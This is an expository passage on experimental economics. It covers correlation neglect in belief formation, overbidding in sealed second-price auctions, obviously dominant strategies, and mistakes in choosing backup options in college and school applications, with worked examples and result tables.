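If people double-count information because they misjudge how others think, they should stop when the repetition comes from a machine that follows a known rule. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for this double-counting, which they call correlation neglect. People estimated an unknown number from four independent, equally reliable computer signals. One group saw the four signals. The other group saw the first signal and three reports, each the average of the first signal and a different one of the other three.

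Suppose that the signals are 20, 8, 10 and 6, so the best estimate is their average, 11. The second group sees 20, 14, 15 and 13. Anyone can recover the missing signals by doubling each report and subtracting 20. Someone who averages the four reports gets 15.5, because this gives the first signal a weight of five eighths instead of a quarter.

Scores ran from 0 for a correct estimate to 1 for a simple average of the figures on the screen. The typical person who saw the reports scored 0.68, which in this example means an estimate of about 14, while the typical person who saw the signals themselves scored 0.05. Higher stakes barely changed either score. Some people ignored the repetition, and others corrected for it fully.

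These people didn't have to judge anyone else's reasoning, whereas Eyster and colleagues' students might have doubted that earlier groups had added up correctly. Double-counting can therefore occur without a social cause, though doubts about other people may add to it when the sources are human. The comparison is less informative about people who stick to their own signal, because nobody in this experiment had a private signal.

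Enke and Zimmermann attribute most of the error to complexity and to people's difficulty noticing the repetition and thinking it through. In a version with less information to combine, the typical person's error score fell to 0, although individual scores varied widely. The students in Eyster and colleagues' experiment also did well when the right answer needed one addition, but badly when they had to work out how many times each number had already been counted.

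## Second-price auctions and college applications

Enke and Zimmermann ruled out doubts about other people's reasoning by replacing the people with machines. Researchers can also rule them out by studying a game in which one option is best whatever the other players do. The best-known example is a second-price auction with private values, where no bidder can do better than bidding what the prize is worth to them.

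### Why beliefs don't matter

Suppose the prize is worth $10 to you, and let m be the highest of the other bids. Your bid determines whether you win, but if you win you pay m, whatever you bid.

- If m is below $10, a bid of $10 wins and earns you 10 − m. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and earns nothing.
- If m is above $10, a bid of $10 loses and costs you nothing. Any other bid either loses too or wins a prize worth less than its price.
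- If m is exactly $10, you earn nothing whether you win or lose.

This covers every possible m, so it makes no difference how likely you think each one is. A bidder who thinks his rivals bid at random should still bid $10. The level-k model, cursed equilibrium and analogy-based expectation equilibrium therefore all predict that people will bid their values, as Li (2017) points out in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*.

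### Sealed bids and rising prices

In 1987 John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that people persistently bid more than their values in sealed second-price auctions. In a rising-price auction, where the last bidder left wins, people dropped out at prices much closer to their values, even though choosing when to drop out is in theory the same decision as choosing a sealed bid. The experiment had only two groups in each format, but many later experiments have also found overbidding in sealed auctions.

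Giebe, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-game Learning and Cognitive Ability in Auctions*, explain why people don't learn from their results. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so overbidding often does no harm. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one of them has a value of 50 but bids 60. If the other bids truthfully, the overbidder wins about six auctions in ten. In five of those six he makes the same profit he would have made by bidding 50. In the other he loses 5 on average.

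Experience with a more instructive auction can improve bidding. Kagel and his co-authors found that people overbid less in sealed second-price auctions after bidding in rising-price auctions, and Harstad confirmed this in 2000. People also did better after an auction in which they marked which prices on a list they would accept.

But the improvement may not come from understanding. Giebe and colleagues had 120 people play 20 second-price auctions and 20 first-price auctions, in which the winner pays his own bid. Half started with each format. Among people who scored low on a test of visual pattern puzzles, starting with first-price auctions cut the share who overbid in second-price auctions by about 20 percentage points. It didn't reduce overbidding among high scorers, who overbid less to begin with. The researchers think the low scorers simply carried over the idea of bidding less. High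 scorers who started with second-price auctions then bid too much in first-price auctions, and earned less than those who had started with first-price auctions.

Overbidding also occurs outside the laboratory, but it is harder to detect there because researchers rarely know what a prize is worth to each bidder. Lee and Malmendier (2007) avoided this problem in *The Bidder's Curse* by studying auctions of a board game on eBay, whose auctions are close to second-price. Two shops sold new copies on the same site at a fixed price throughout the study, so nobody had a good reason to bid more than that. Even so, 42 per cent of the auctions ended above the fixed price. Only 17 per cent of bidders ever bid above it, but the highest bidder wins, so a few people can set many of the prices. Bidders with more eBay experience were just as likely to overbid.

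Beliefs about rivals can't easily explain these bids. Lee and Malmendier think some people forgot about the fixed price and others enjoyed winning. If someone is willing to pay extra for the pleasure of winning, the high bid may not be a mistake.

### When the best option is easy to see

Li's theory, which also predicted the results with two real companies in the takeover game, explains why people do better in auctions where the price rises. A strategy is dominant if it is always at least as good as any alternative. It is *obviously* dominant if, from the first point where it differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best.

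Bidding $10 in the sealed auction fails this test. A bid of $11 might win the prize at $5, for a gain of $5, while a bid of $10 might lose and earn nothing. To see that $10 is better, you have to notice that a $10 bid would also have won whenever an $11 bid won at $5.

In the rising-price auction, suppose the item is worth $10 to you and the price has reached $6. If you leave now, you get nothing, and if you plan to stay until $10, the worst that can happen is that you also get nothing. Above $10, leaving earns nothing and staying can't earn more. The right choice therefore passes the test at every price.

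Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant by knowing only the possible results of each option, without knowing which results occur together. Suppose option L pays $4 or $2 and option R pays $3 or $1, depending on another player's move. If the same move produces both of the higher payments, L always pays a dollar more. But if R pays $3 when L pays $2, L is sometimes worse. Someone who knows only the possible payments can't tell these two games apart, so he can't recognise that L is dominant in the first.

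To test the theory, Li had 144 students at Ohio State University play in fixed groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of either the sealed or the rising-price auction. It then played ten rounds of a variant in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3, and paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. Truthful bidding is still best in this variant, and no participant would have known the format from real life.

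Finally, each group divided four cash prizes, with players in a random order of priority. In one version, players ranked the prizes in advance, and each in turn received the highest remaining prize on their list. In the other, they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Ranking the prizes by value is dominant in the first version, but only the second version has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to take the most valuable prize left.

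| | Sealed bids or lists | Rising price or picking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Same, unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Same, unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Rounds in which the prizes went to the wrong people | 36% | 7% |

(The error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, in either direction.)

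The errors in the sealed auction were large, since the winner would have earned only about $4 on average with truthful bidding. The gap in the prize-allocation game also persisted when another 404 people played it just once, for prizes of up to $15. A taste for winning auctions can't explain mistakes in ranking cash prizes, and neither can generosity, since the total was fixed.

The auction results support Li's theory less strongly than the prize results do, because the rising-price auction differed from the sealed one in other ways. For example, it showed people how many rivals were still bidding, which might have helped them even if the best choice had not been obvious.

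The committee vote is a counterexample to the idea that people find obviously dominant strategies. With seven red balls and three blue ones, voting blue is obviously dominant because it always wins the prize, yet few people did it. Niederle and Vespa suspect that Li's test predicts behaviour best when the format puts people in the situation that matters. A rising-price auction does this by having bidders decide at $11 whether to go on, but in the ordinary vote people have to work out for themselves that they should think about a split between the computers.

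### Choosing two colleges

Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2020), in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, studied a similar difficulty in a decision with no other players. Students at Penn State University ranked two of three imaginary colleges. A computer drew a test score from 0 to 99, with every score equally likely. Each student went to the first college on their list whose cutoff they reached, and received that college's prize.

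| College | Prize | Lowest score accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 50 |
| B | $5 | 45 |
| C | $2.50 | None |

Listing A and then B pays $10 half the time and $5 if the student's score is between 45 and 49, which happens 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it pays nothing, so the average is 0.5 × $10 + 0.05 × $5 = $5.25. Listing A and then C pays $10 half the time and $2.50 otherwise, for an average of $6.25. The second list is safer and pays more on average, but 48.5 per cent of the 165 students chose the first, and only 44.9 per cent chose the second.

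As a second choice after A, College B is worth only 50 cents, compared with $2.50 for C. B matters only if A has rejected the applicant, which means the applicant's score is below 50. B accepts only five of those 50 scores, so the applicant has a 10 per cent chance of $5. B looks attractive because it accepts 55 per cent of all scores.

A student who ignores this connection thinks B would still accept her 55 per cent of the time after A rejects her. She values the list of A and B at 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.55 × $5, or about $6.38. This is slightly more than $6.25, but the list is also riskier, so a cautious student could make the same mistake and still choose A and C. That may be why the students split almost evenly.

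Two further checks indicate that the choice of A and B was a mistake rather than a taste for risk. In one, each college had its own test, and B's cutoff was 90. Each list gave the same chances of each prize as before, but only 10.9 per cent of students chose A and B. In the other, students saw the two lists written as plain gambles, and 92.7 per cent preferred the one that matched A and C.

### Three possible causes and their remedies

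Niederle and Vespa distinguish three reasons why someone might choose A and B. The first is literal correlation neglect, in which the student believes the colleges' decisions are unrelated. The remedy would be to stress that both colleges use the same exam. Literal neglect seems unlikely to be the full explanation, though. In a second experiment, Rees-Jones and colleagues let people continue only if they could correctly say whether there was one test or several, and the participants' choices still fitted a model in which they treated the colleges' decisions as completely independent. But participants may have known there was one test without seeing that it linked the decisions.

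The second possible cause is miscalculation. A student may know that the decisions are linked but be unable to work out the odds. Niederle and Vespa think this is implausible and suggest testing it by asking which scores a person rejected by A could have. If miscalculation were the cause, showing people the odds should help.

The third is a failure of contingent thinking. The student could choose well if she imagined that A had rejected her, but she doesn't think to do so. The remedy is to tell her to imagine it before she picks a second college.

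Rees-Jones and colleagues tested several kinds of help on 1,999 people online, each of whom made one choice. The figures combine results from the problem above and two similar ones.

| Version | Chose A and B | Chose A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 21% | 63% |
| One test, no help | 37% | 39% |
| Saw the odds for their list and could change it | 38% | 47% |
| Read which scores lead to which college | 36% | 41% |
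| Chose the first college, then the second on a new screen | 35% | 47% |
| Did extra practice | 34% | 48% |
| Read advice based on official British guidance | 28% | 53% |

Only the British advice significantly reduced the share who chose A and B. The advice was to treat the second choice as a backup, which people would attend only if their score was too low for the first choice and high enough for the second. It removed roughly half of the gap between one test and separate tests, though the estimate is imprecise.

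The result fits a failure of contingent thinking, because the advice describes the case that matters. But the advice also tells people what to do, so they could have followed it without thinking about that case. The practice results are stronger evidence. Of the people who did extra practice, 91 per cent correctly worked out at the first attempt where a student with a given list and score would end up. Most could apply the rules to a given score, but many still listed A and B when they had to choose without being given one.

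Showing people the odds helped less than the results with plain gambles would suggest. Of those who saw the odds, 89 per cent kept their original list, perhaps because they were reluctant to reconsider their choice. The experiment can't show whether they would have chosen better if they had seen the odds first.

### Backup choices that can't work

Most British students apply to university before they know their final exam grades, and universities make offers that depend on those grades. A student then accepts one offer as a "firm" choice and another as "insurance". The insurance offer counts only if the student misses the grades for the firm one, so it should require lower grades.

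Rees-Jones and colleagues report that 42 per cent of students who applied before getting their grades chose an insurance offer with conditions at least as strict as those of their firm choice. Such a backup is useless except in extremely rare circumstances, whatever the student thinks of the two universities. In a review of the system, 40 per cent of institutions supported banning insurance choices that were more selective than the firm choice. The review also found that the system's jargon confused students, so some may have misunderstood the rules rather than reasoned badly about them.

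In Kenya, pupils likewise choose secondary schools before taking the exam that determines admission. Adrienne Lucas and Isaac Mbiti found that, among the top 5 per cent of pupils in 2004, 36 per cent listed a second national school that was more selective than their first. This mistake cut their chance of getting into a national school by more than two percentage points. The average chance for the whole group was 7.2 per cent.

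Researchers can identify only the most extreme mistakes from admissions records, because they don't know how much each student values each school. Counts based on these records would miss a student who listed A and B in the laboratory problem, since B would still have accepted her if she had scored between 45 and 49.
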